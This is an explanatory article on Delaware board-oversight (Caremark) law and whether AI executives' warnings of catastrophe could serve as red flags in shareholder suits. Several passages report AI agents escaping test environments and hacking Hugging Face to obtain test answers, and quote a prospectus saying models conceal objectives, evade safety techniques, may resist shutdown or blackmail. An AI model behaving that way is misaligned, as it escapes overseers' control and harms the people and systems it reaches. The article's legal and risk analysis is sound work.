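# AI executives' public warnings of catastrophe as evidence in board oversight lawsuits

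## What is a board oversight claim, and what must it prove?

A board oversight claim is a lawsuit that accuses a company's directors of failing, in bad faith, to oversee it. It arises under Delaware corporate law, and lawyers usually call it a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care business. Shareholders have brought such claims over illegal payments to doctors, unreported suspicious bank transactions, and contaminated ice cream. AI companies raise a new question because some of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could cause mass death or human extinction. If a chief executive says that his product may end humanity, the company keeps building it, and something then goes badly wrong, has the board knowingly disregarded a risk?

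In a board oversight claim under Delaware law, a court would ask what the directors themselves knew and whether they chose to neglect a duty they understood they had. The size of the harm does not settle the claim, and neither does a public warning showing that somebody at the company foresaw it.

### What directors owe, and who can sue them

American companies choose which state to incorporate in, and that state's law governs relations between shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company does business. Many large companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, have chosen Delaware. Delaware judges decided the best-known oversight cases, which concern a bank in Alabama, a health-care company in Illinois and an ice cream maker in Texas. Such cases start in the Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes without a jury, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme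 Court.

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate properly, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in the honest belief that they are serving the company's interests. Under the business judgment rule, courts defer heavily to directors on the duty of care. Allen (1996), the head of the Court of Chancery, wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that a judge may think a board's decision "stupid" or even "egregious" and still have no ground for holding the directors liable, so long as they reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to advance the company's interests.

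When directors harm a company, the legal claim belongs to the company. But the directors also decide whether the company sues, and they rarely want to sue themselves. A shareholder can instead bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Since this takes the decision away from the board, the shareholder must first either ask the board to sue or show that asking would be pointless because at least half of the directors could not decide the question fairly (demand futility).

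An oversight claim is about the company's losses. People injured by a product have their own claims under other law. The direst AI warnings describe disasters that nobody would survive, so in practice an oversight claim would follow a smaller disaster that costs the company a great deal but doesn't destroy it.

### From Allis-Chalmers to Stone v. Ritter

The line of cases begins with *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co* (1963), a shareholder suit over price-fixing that reached the Delaware Supreme Court. Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment, employed more than 31,000 people, and left most pricing to department managers. From 1956 some of its employees conspired with rival manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids, and the company pleaded guilty. No evidence showed that any director had known, so the shareholders argued that the directors should have had a system to catch the scheme. The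 justices rejected that argument, holding that directors could trust their subordinates until something made them suspicious and had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage". But if directors ignored a cause for suspicion, the justices said, liability "might well follow".

The shareholders in that case thought that federal orders from 1937 had given the directors cause for suspicion. Allis-Chalmers had consented to the orders, which barred it and nine other companies from fixing prices on certain equipment. Three of the later directors knew about the orders but had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the orders forbade and had consented only to avoid the expense of contesting them. The Delaware Supreme Court held that in these circumstances the orders were "notice of nothing". Although the orders concerned the same kind of misconduct at the same company, they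 did not count as a warning, largely because the directors who knew of them had concluded that the company had done nothing wrong. The same reasoning could defeat a plaintiff who uses a public statement to prove what a board knew.

The Caremark decision, the most famous statement of a board's duty to monitor, came thirty-three years later. Caremark had consulting contracts and research grants with physicians, some of whom prescribed or recommended its services to Medicare patients, and federal law prohibits paying for referrals. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid roughly $250 million in all. Shareholders sued the directors and settled for a set of compliance promises, so Allen had to decide only whether the settlement was fair. He approved it and called the underlying claims extremely weak. The shareholders would probably have lost if the case had not settled.

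Allen added to the earlier law a duty that applies before anyone suspects wrongdoing. He reasoned that a board cannot do its job without timely information, and that new federal sentencing guidelines had given companies strong reasons to detect their own violations. Directors must therefore try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system they judge adequate. How detailed the system should be is a matter of business judgment, and no system catches everything. Directors would be liable for not knowing about misconduct only if there was "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", such as never trying to ensure that a reporting system existed. He conceded that this was a high bar but argued that a lower one would deter qualified people from serving on boards.

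Allen had treated oversight as part of the duty of care but made a lack of good faith the condition of liability, and for some years nobody could say exactly what that meant. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court gave three examples of bad faith in its Disney decision, a case about a severance payment to a departing president of the Walt Disney Company: a director acts for some purpose other than the company's best interests, acts with intent to violate positive law (binding statutes and regulations), or "intentionally fails to act in the face of a known duty to act", which the court described as conscious disregard of his duties.

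Later that year, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the same court applied the third example to oversight. Two swindlers had run a Ponzi scheme through accounts at a branch of AmSouth, an Alabama bank, and employees had failed to file the suspicious-activity reports that federal law requires. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and a federal regulator found that the board and management had not adequately overseen the bank's anti-money-laundering program. The directors still won. Justice Holland (2006) relied on a consultant's report that described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, quarterly reviews by a board committee, and annual presentations to the board in each of the previous five years. In his view, the shareholders, who had conceded that no red flags ever reached the directors, were trying to equate a bad outcome with bad faith.

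Holland also settled that the duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty. He wrote that a director who acts in bad faith breaches that duty even without a financial conflict of interest or any personal gain. Under Allen's list in Caremark, shareholders could still rely on showing that directors should have known of violations. Since Holland's 2006 opinion, they have had to show that the directors knew they were not meeting their obligations.

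### The two kinds of claim

An oversight claim can take either of two forms. In a reporting-system claim, the shareholder alleges that the board made no good-faith effort to set up any system that would bring serious risks to its attention. Holland described the second form as having a system and consciously failing to monitor it. In practice this is usually a red-flag claim, which alleges that signs of serious trouble reached the board and the board consciously did nothing. The lower court in the AmSouth case said that, for such a claim, the shareholders would have needed to plead facts showing that the board was aware that the bank's controls were inadequate, that the inadequacy would lead to illegal activity, and that the board chose to leave the problem alone.

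The two forms call for nearly opposite evidence. A shareholder bringing a reporting-system claim looks for signs that the board did not monitor the danger, such as minutes that never mention it and the absence of a committee responsible for it. A shareholder bringing a red-flag claim looks for proof that a warning reached the board. A chief executive's public warning could in principle help with either claim. It might show that everyone at the company understood which risk most needed watching, which would make the board's failure to discuss it look worse. The shareholder might also offer the warning as the red flag itself, but that is harder because Delaware courts are strict about how specific a red flag must be.

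### How bad is bad faith?

Suppose an AI developer's safety team sends the board a report that a model has evaded its controls. A director who skims the report and misses the important page is negligent. If every director knows about the report but the board approves the model's release after a ten-minute discussion without anyone opening it, a court might well call that gross negligence. If the directors also understood that they had a duty to read it, their conduct is close to bad faith. Bad faith is clearer if they read the report, recognise that they have a duty to respond, and do nothing because the launch is a week away. The most extreme case is a director who intends harm, such as one who has bet against the company's shares and hopes the launch will fail.

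Holland, following Disney, treated bad faith as worse than gross negligence and different in kind, so no amount of carelessness amounts to it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb points out in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*, its note on the AmSouth ruling, that a board also does not become liable by falling short of its industry's best practice. But Disney's third example does not require any wish to hurt the company, and the directors who let the report drop may sincerely hope that everything turns out fine.

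Executives' warnings are useful as evidence because what a director knew is hard to prove, and a person who has described a danger in his own words cannot easily claim that he never thought of it. But knowing about a danger is different from knowing that one is neglecting a duty. If a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at ten percent and his board spends heavily on reducing it, his statement helps prove that he knew of the danger, but the spending is evidence that the board did not disregard its duty.

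Some legal writers have begun to apply the doctrine to AI, so far without changing its mental element. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that boards' growing reliance on AI for compliance monitoring changes how directors prove good faith but not the standard of liability. That seems right, though his account of the AmSouth case is wrong. He says liability depended on a failure to respond to repeated violations, but the shareholders in that case conceded that there were no red flags, and they lost.

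### Why exculpation makes bad faith decisive

Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law lets a company put an exculpation clause in its charter that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Companies adopt these clauses "almost universally", according to the National Law Review. The clauses cannot cover disloyalty or conduct in bad faith.

A director with this protection owes no damages for negligence or even gross negligence; personal liability begins at bad faith. AmSouth's charter contained such a clause, and Holland called it critical to the shareholders' argument because whether the directors faced any real threat of liability depended on whether the clause protected them.

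Moving oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty both helped and hurt shareholders. Had it remained a matter of care alone, exculpation clauses would have made damages claims for poor oversight nearly worthless. A loyalty claim survives such a clause, but shareholders must prove a guilty state of mind. *The Ungovernable Machine*, a Stanford Law School post about AI systems that modify themselves, argues that directors of companies deploying such systems remain exposed to an oversight claim even with an exculpation clause, but that a governance failure alone would not be enough. Its example of a stronger case is a board that is specifically advised that certain design decisions will make a system impossible to monitor, and that goes ahead without requiring adequate controls.

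### Getting past the first motion

Most oversight claims end well before trial. In an ordinary civil suit, the plaintiff can begin with a fairly general complaint and use discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony, to find the details. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit without first asking the board to sue must meet a stricter rule. Before he gets discovery, his complaint must state with particularity the facts that excuse him from asking, which in an oversight case are largely the facts that suggest bad faith. If those facts are insufficient, the judge dismisses the case.

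Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder can demand to inspect company books and records before suing, and may obtain board minutes and policies. If he then sues, the judge must draw every reasonable inference in his favour from the specific facts he pleads, but not from bare conclusions. Executives' public statements are easier to get than minutes, since anyone can quote them with the date and exact words, but they reveal very little about what happened in the boardroom.

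Allen called oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which a plaintiff might hope to win, and judges have repeated the phrase since. The blog Delaware Litigation reports that many of the state's judges and lawyers believe these are the hardest derivative claims to get past the threshold. They usually fail because, as Strine (2019) explained in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, plaintiffs generally have to concede that the board had some relevant system, such as a committee, regular reports or outside auditors. His example was a suit against the directors of General Motors, which the Court of Chancery dismissed although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. GM had a system for reporting risk to the board, and the shareholders' real complaint was that it should have had a better one.

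### The ice cream case

The claim before Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, is the best example of one that survived. Blue Bell Creameries, of Brenham, Texas, made ice cream and little else. In early 2015 an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its products, and three people died. The company recalled everything it had sold, shut all its plants, laid off more than a third of its workers, and ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders. Blue Bell was a private company, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes, so directors of private companies can face such suits too.

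Jack Marchand, a shareholder, first asked for the company's records, as the courts recommend. His complaint compared what management had learned with what the minutes showed the board discussing. From 2009 onwards, federal and state inspectors had found problems in the plants, including condensation dripping into cartons, and the federal Food and Drug Administration had reported some of these findings directly to the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported two of these positives on January 20 and 24, 2014, but the minutes of the January 29 board meeting don't mention them. The directors heard about "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency in April and were told in September that a sanitation audit had gone well. The board met on February 19, 2015, six days after Texas health officials had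 notified the company of listeria in its samples, but did not discuss listeria until after a limited recall had begun.

The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and regular reports from managers on operations, and the judge thought Marchand was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly, which is not an oversight claim. The Supreme Court reversed. Strine wrote that these measures showed monitoring by management, while the duty belongs to the board. Blue Bell's board had no committee for food safety, no regular time set aside for it, and no rule that managers must pass safety reports to the board. If general discussion of operations were enough, he reasoned, no oversight claim could succeed, because managers discuss operations at every board meeting. A board has wide discretion over the design of its monitoring system, but it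 must make a good-faith effort to have one, or in Strine's word, "try". He called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells one kind of food, and concluded that a board that had made no effort to stay informed about it had not met this requirement.

The court took Marchand's alleged facts as true and let him proceed to discovery, but it did not find that any director had acted in bad faith. His claim against the board was a reporting-system claim, not a red-flag claim, because the directors had never seen the test results. Kruse's knowledge mattered to that claim mainly as a sign that nothing obliged him to tell them.

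It is unclear how far the ruling applies to AI. According to Stanford Law School's post, the safety and controllability of self-modifying AI could plausibly be treated as "mission critical" at a company whose core product depends on it, although no court has said so and the Blue Bell case arose from an immediate physical danger in a regulated industry. An executive's warning that AI may one day kill everyone is also usually much less definite than a similar warning from Blue Bell would have been. If Kruse had told a television interviewer in 2014 that his ice cream might kill people, he would have been talking about identified bacteria in particular plants, in breach of food-safety rules already in force. His directors would have found it very hard to plead ignorance, and Marchand might have had a red-flag claim against them as well.

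## What have the leaders of AI companies said about catastrophe?

A shareholder who wants to use an executive's warning has to start with its exact words, because the best-known warnings are about different things. Some executives have talked about human extinction, and others about AI going badly in some way they didn't define. Most were describing AI in general rather than their own company's models, and few gave a date.

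The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled public statements by the leaders of the main developers. The table draws on that compilation and on Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), a news report from the event where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the most quoted number. The compilation is second-hand, so anyone citing it in a complaint should check the originals. For example, it dates the remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to 2024 but links to a Guardian article from October 2023.

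| Speaker and date | Occasion | Wording | Subject and period | Hedge or remedy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), September 17, 2025 | On stage at the Axios AI+ DC Summit | "25% chance that things go really, really badly" | AI in general; no period | 75% chance that things go "really, really well" | Axios |
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | Summit in Saudi Arabia | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | AI in general; no period | None quoted | Future of Life Institute |
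| Musk, 2014 | Remark reported by Live Science | "biggest existential threat" | AI in general; no period | Called for regulatory oversight | Future of Life Institute |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), 2015 | Remark quoted by Stanford in 2024 | AI will "lead to the end of the world" | AI in general; no period | "probably, most likely, sort of" | Future of Life Institute |
| Altman, 2023 | Company blog post | OpenAI will proceed as if the risks are "existential" | OpenAI's own work; no period | A precaution, not a prediction | Future of Life Institute |
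| Amodei, July 2023 | Warning to US senators | AI could enable the creation of bioweapons (paraphrase) | AI in general; two to three years | None quoted | Future of Life Institute |
| Musk, September 2023 | Meeting with US senators | "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all" | AI in general; no period | "above zero" | Future of Life Institute |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), October 2023 | The Guardian | Treat AI risks "as seriously as other major global challenges, like climate change" | AI in general; no period | Urged a faster global response | Future of Life Institute |
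| Amodei, February 2025 | Business Insider | "threats to the lives of millions of people" | Misuse and AI autonomy; powerful AI possible by 2026 or 2027 | None quoted | Future of Life Institute |
| Sundar Pichai (Google), 2025 | Lex Fridman's podcast | "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | AI in general; no period | "optimistic" about the doom scenarios | Axios |

### Estimates with a number

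Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term and instead gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He didn't say what would count. Extinction would, but so might a lasting dictatorship or an engineered pandemic that most people survived. He gave the remaining 75 percent to things going well, which leaves no room for a middling outcome, so he was probably speaking loosely rather than reporting a calculation.

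Journalists have since made Amodei's number sound like an estimate of human extinction. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, wrote that he puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him correctly, but places the quote among views that supposedly echo an employee's estimate of human extinction. A complaint that treated the 25 percent as an extinction estimate would overstate what Amodei said on that stage. But his lawyers would also have trouble arguing that he meant something milder, because VandeHei had asked about the destruction of humanity and Amodei never said he was answering about anything else.

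Musk's 10 to 20 percent is just as vague, because "goes bad" could mean many things. A remark he made in July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, may be more awkward for him. He said AI would most likely be good, but he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. He sounds as if he had accepted a danger and carried on, although he was describing his feelings, not a decision at xAI.

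In September 2026, Altman said that even a 10 percent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. He also said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing safety concerns. Unlike Amodei and Musk, he named extinction and a period. But he was describing how much risk anyone should tolerate rather than estimating the risk, and he could hold that view even if he thought the real risk was much lower. The newspaper quotes only the word "unacceptable", so a plaintiff would need to find the original remark.

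### Warnings without a number

Altman's line about the end of the world is probably the most repeated of the older warnings and one of the least useful in court. He said it months before he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, and people usually include the second half, about the great companies that would emerge in the meantime, which makes it sound like a dark joke. Musk made his 2014 remark about nine years before he started xAI. Both men had evidently thought about the danger before founding their companies, but neither could have been describing how his company was managing it.

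The 2023 blog post is better evidence because Altman was writing about what OpenAI itself would do. He promised that the company would proceed as if the risks were existential. A shareholder can compare that promise with the company's later conduct, even though making it did not commit Altman to the view that the risks are existential.

Many of the same people signed a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. They agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is the clearest reference to extinction in the older record, but it includes no probability or date, no mention of any company, and no remedy beyond taking the problem seriously. The Future of Life Institute lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among the signatories, along with Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei,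 and Adam D'Angelo, a member of OpenAI's board. Two co-founders of xAI signed, but Musk is not on the institute's list. Zhang Peng, who runs the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed a separate statement that AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

Amodei returned to the subject in a long essay in January 2026. He wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it, according to Quartz. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expected AI could, within a year or two, match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and produce things as dangerous as biological agents. He gave no date for a disaster. He also said he was optimistic, provided that AI leaders and governments were candid and took the threats more seriously.

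### Amodei's September 2026 essay and the replies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on the industry to slow down. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had been breaking out of test environments since July. In the most serious incident, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a test.

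Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm like that might be able to take over "the entire internet", as Financial Express quotes him, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A disaster like that would be costly but far short of extinction, and it could lead to an oversight claim. The warning also includes a date and a mechanism, and Amodei connected it to things that had already happened. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, but now called the situation "totally different" because current systems supplied much more evidence of what they could do and how they failed. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he also acknowledged lesser incidents at Anthropic, although that article misdescribes the Hugging Face attack as a joint project between the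 two companies.

The essay would also help the defence. Amodei proposed independent evaluators with employee-like access to the companies, coordination among leading developers, and international cooperation, but he did not ask for a halt to training. In a passage quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic warns of 'catastrophic AI risks' ahead of $100b IPO*, he wrote that the risk could fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" and researchers used the time well. He also opened with the benefits. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces his prediction that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, followed by his admission that the risks are "serious".

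Altman replied on X the same day that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators. He added that the subject had been "a primary topic of discussions we’ve had at OpenAI in recent weeks". A shareholder's lawyer would notice that statement because it shows that people at OpenAI were discussing the problem, though it doesn't show whether directors took part. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", without saying which of Amodei's claims he meant. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" at a "critical moment" and linked it to his July proposal, in which he had warned of growing cyber, biological and nuclear risks and suggested a body to test frontier models before release. Subscribers have already cited the September exchange in an antitrust suit.

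The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council on September 23. The council publishes verbatim records of its formal meetings, so their words would be easier to prove than most of the remarks in the table.

Amodei later wrote a second essay on pacing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei again opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without much argument, that it will turn out well if everyone does their job. Defence lawyers could quote those optimistic passages in their clients' favour.

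### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. A draft seen by Reuters a month earlier already contained the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). The State of AI points out that a company's officers and directors sign a prospectus, whereas an interview commits only the person speaking.

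The surrounding text narrows the phrase considerably. The Associated Press account in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* shows that Anthropic was describing concerns about advanced AI systems developed without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly systems that people misuse, weaponise or allow to run with a high degree of autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that these concerns came from people "within our organization" and from outside researchers, regulators and others. Anthropic therefore told investors that some people, including some of its own, are worried, but it did not adopt the worry as the company's view or claim that its present models could end humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and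 in the passive voice. Some news reports missed the distinction between reporting these concerns and sharing them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, for example, reports that the company said its own technology could pose such risks.

Less dramatic passages may matter more to a plaintiff because they are about Anthropic's own models. Nolan reports that the company admitted its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well the models follow their makers' intentions "may decline as a result". In the draft, Anthropic called the models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". It also wrote that models might "resist shutdown", and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic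 incident.

None of these warnings includes a probability, and companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including failure to keep key staff. Listing a danger is good evidence that the company had thought of it, but weak evidence that anyone there considered it likely. The prospectus is also more cautious in tone than Amodei's essays.

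### Employees and a new director

The bluntest statements of September 2026 came from former employees rather than executives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic a few months before, resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a broadcast carried by TPT that Coxon had concluded that no company could build the technology safely under competitive pressure. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, also warned that AI companies were underinvesting in safety.

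Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon but did not resign. He leads Anthropic's team for alignment science, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Unlike Amodei's 25 percent, this estimate is clearly about extinction and covers a stated period. He also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. This second statement is about the company's own preparations, and Hubinger is in charge of much of that work. However, he is not a director, and his "we" does not establish what the board believed.

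Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and its safety committee on September 9, 2026. Axios quotes his warning about what will happen if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He thinks most people could then die. He gave no number or date, and his warning is conditional, with better alignment as the remedy. Because he gave the warning himself, a plaintiff would not have to show that it reached this director.

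### Leaders who play the danger down

A Meta shareholder would find much less to quote. In 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described AI deception as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said the company focused more on the risks it could already see. But he thought the concern about bioweapons made sense, and said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company getting hold of very powerful AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the existential threat "complete B.S." DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public.

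Other leaders have changed their emphasis depending on the occasion. Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" on a podcast in 2025, but told a summit in Paris the same year that "the biggest risk could be missing out". In 2023 Altman urged senators to create federal licensing for AI, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in the field.

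## Is an extinction estimate a red flag?

Delaware judges use the term "red flag" more narrowly than most people do. They look for a warning that reached the directors, identified a particular failing inside their company, and described a harm similar to the one that followed. No single opinion lists these as a three-part test, but shareholders have lost cases for lack of each one. A chief executive's famous estimate of catastrophe, such as a 25 percent chance, has very likely reached the directors, but it's much less likely to identify a failing at their company or describe a harm like the one they later face.

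### Public signs of a crash

The closest precedent is a shareholder suit against Citigroup's directors over the American mortgage crisis. Citigroup had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, and in January 2008 it announced an $18.1 billion write-down for a single quarter. The shareholders accused the directors of ignoring red flags dating back to 2005, when the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the New York Times that the housing market was approaching "the final, feverish stages of a speculative bubble". They also cited later bankruptcies of subprime lenders, rating agencies' downgrades of mortgage bonds, and the failure of two Bear Stearns hedge funds.

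Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the oversight claim. He wrote that knowing the mortgage market was deteriorating and might get worse would not show that the directors knew of any wrongdoing at Citigroup or were disregarding a duty. He wanted specific facts suggesting that something had alerted the board to possible misconduct at the company, but found "little more than portions of public documents". The shareholders also had not explained what was wrong with the board's monitoring, which included an audit and risk committee that had met twenty-three times in two years.

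The shareholders also argued that these directors should have been unusually alert because Citigroup had earlier paid about $120 million over transactions that helped the energy company Enron hide its true finances. Some of those transactions used the same kind of investment vehicle that later held subprime mortgages. Chandler saw no relevant connection. He contrasted a federal case, *McCall v. Scott*, in which an earlier investigation had concerned the same type of questionable billing as the later suit. On his reasoning, a past scandal can put directors on notice only of more trouble of the same type.

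Chandler accepted that a claim over unmonitored business risk might succeed on some facts. Gentile and Christensen (2009), lawyers at one of the firms that defended the case, concluded that such a claim would be even harder to win than an ordinary oversight claim.

If Citigroup's own chief executive had told a conference in 2006 that there was a 25 percent chance of the mortgage market going really badly, the shareholders would have had much better evidence than Krugman's column that he knew about the danger. But Chandler had held that knowing about the danger was not enough, and the remark would still have described a market rather than a fault in Citigroup's controls. An AI executive's extinction estimate likewise shows knowledge of a danger without identifying a fault in the company's controls.

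### Three accidents in one mine

Warning signs from inside the company can still fail as red flags. Hecla Mining had three serious accidents at its Lucky Friday silver mine in Idaho in 2011. A rock fall killed a miner in April. In November moving rock pulled in two contractors, killing one, and in December a rock burst, a sudden failure of overstressed rock, injured seven people. The federal mine safety regulator issued 59 citations and 15 orders in connection with the December accident. It then made Hecla close the mine's main access shaft, and the company cut its 2012 silver production forecast from more than 9.5 million ounces to 7 million.

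In *South v. Baker*, Laster (2012) described a red flag as evidence of illegality that the board learns about and consciously fails to act on. The shareholders, Steven and Linda South, had not alleged what anyone told the directors about the accidents, how the directors responded, or how the accidents were connected. They relied on a report on the April death in which the regulator blamed "management". But the regulator meant the mine's principal operating officials, and criticized matters such as the length of the rock bolts. One of those officials, the chief executive, sat on the board, but the Souths needed to implicate at least half of its seven members.

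Four directors also belonged to a safety committee, and the Souths argued that they must have known. Laster rejected this too. Delaware judges do not infer that committee members knew about a problem merely because it was their job to watch for it. At the hearing, the Souths' lawyer argued instead that three accidents in a year were enough. Laster wrote that in a large company doing dangerous work, three apparently unrelated accidents could easily happen without the board's involvement.

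He left open whether fatal accidents can be red flags. He agreed that ignoring mine safety violations could "certainly" support an oversight claim, and he criticised the Souths for never asking to see the board's records. The Souths would have had a much better case with minutes showing that the directors had read about the same fault after each accident.

### Signs that were specific enough

Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market in 2014 and depended heavily on Roci, an experimental treatment for lung cancer. Under the trial's rules, a tumour counted as having responded only if a later scan confirmed that it had shrunk. Clovis told investors that about 60 percent of patients had responded.

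According to the shareholders, the board's own papers contradicted that figure. In June 2014 managers told the directors that the response rate would improve "as patients get to their second and third scans", which implied that some responses were still unconfirmed. A slide later that year carried the note "*Unconfirmed". In December the directors reviewed a forecast that the rate "could be less than 50%". They then signed an annual report that repeated the inflated figures. In November 2015 Clovis announced a confirmed rate as low as 28 to 34 percent, and its shares immediately lost 70 percent of their value, or more than $1 billion.

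In *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Slights (2019) allowed the oversight claim to proceed. He was assuming the shareholders' allegations were true, so his ruling was not a finding that the directors had acted in bad faith. The warning signs could support the claim because they appeared in papers the directors had reviewed, concerned the company's own clinical trial, and revealed the fault that made the shares collapse.

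None of the quoted papers contained an outright statement to the directors that anyone was breaking the rules. An asterisk and one word could serve as a warning because the shareholders alleged that every director knew the regulator would approve the drug only on confirmed responses. In *In re Clovis*, Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019) highlight Slights's statement that boards must exercise oversight "more rigorously" where regulations govern a company's mission-critical operations. But they also note that a shareholder who says the board failed to monitor its compliance system must show red flags of non-compliance.

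*Teamsters v. Chou* (2020) involved the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, whose subsidiary illegally repackaged cancer drugs. According to Stanford Law School, the board received years of warnings about compliance, including a Department of Justice subpoena, before the company paid $885 million in criminal and civil penalties. The judge found a substantial likelihood of liability. A subpoena is probably less frightening than an essay about human extinction, and it does not prove that a company has broken the law, but it is addressed to one company and concerns conduct that the directors can investigate immediately.

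Stanford Law School also suggests a comparable sign for an officer at a company whose AI systems modify themselves. It could be an internal report that a system has begun erasing its logs, or that its safety measurements have drifted outside documented limits, when nobody has told the board's risk or audit committee.

### Testing the 25 percent

Suppose criminals use one of Anthropic's models to shut down a payment network, and the company ends up paying tens of billions of dollars. A shareholder sues the directors and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly" as the red flag.

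The directors' lawyers would reply that Amodei was talking about AI in general, so his estimate applied as much to every other developer's directors as to Anthropic's. He named no date, model or defective control, so a director who took him seriously would still not have known what to fix. The estimate is also so broad that it loosely fits almost any disaster without closely matching this one. Chandler asked why, if directors are liable for missing the signs of a crash, they should not also be liable for failing to profit from "red (or green?) flags". Amodei also gave a 75 percent chance of things going really well, so by that reasoning his estimate could count as a green flag as well as a red one.

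The shareholder can reasonably reply that Krugman could not see Citigroup's books, whereas Amodei runs Anthropic and can see test results that the public cannot, so his estimate may rest partly on inside information. His estimate also concerned Anthropic's core product, while subprime mortgages were only one part of a very large bank's business. If safety is as central to an AI developer as it was to an ice cream maker or a company with one promising drug, Anthropic's directors should have been watching closely for signs of danger.

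Public attention may also help plaintiffs. Irvin, Tucker and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, argue in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* that a red-flag claim becomes more likely as whistleblowers, governance experts and others publicise the risks that opaque AI tools pose to a company. They are writing about companies that use AI to make decisions, not about AI developers. They rely on a 2023 ruling about a McDonald's officer who was responsible for workplace safety. The judge inferred that he knew about signs of sexual harassment, partly because the company was under widespread scrutiny from inside and outside. But that scrutiny concerned allegations at McDonald's itself. The ruling would be a better precedent for using the 25 percent estimate if the judge had relied only on publicity about harassment in American workplaces generally.

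The directors have the stronger argument. The shareholder's points help show that the directors knew about the danger and should have been paying attention, but none identifies what they saw and ignored. A general estimate like Amodei's is probably not a red flag on its own.

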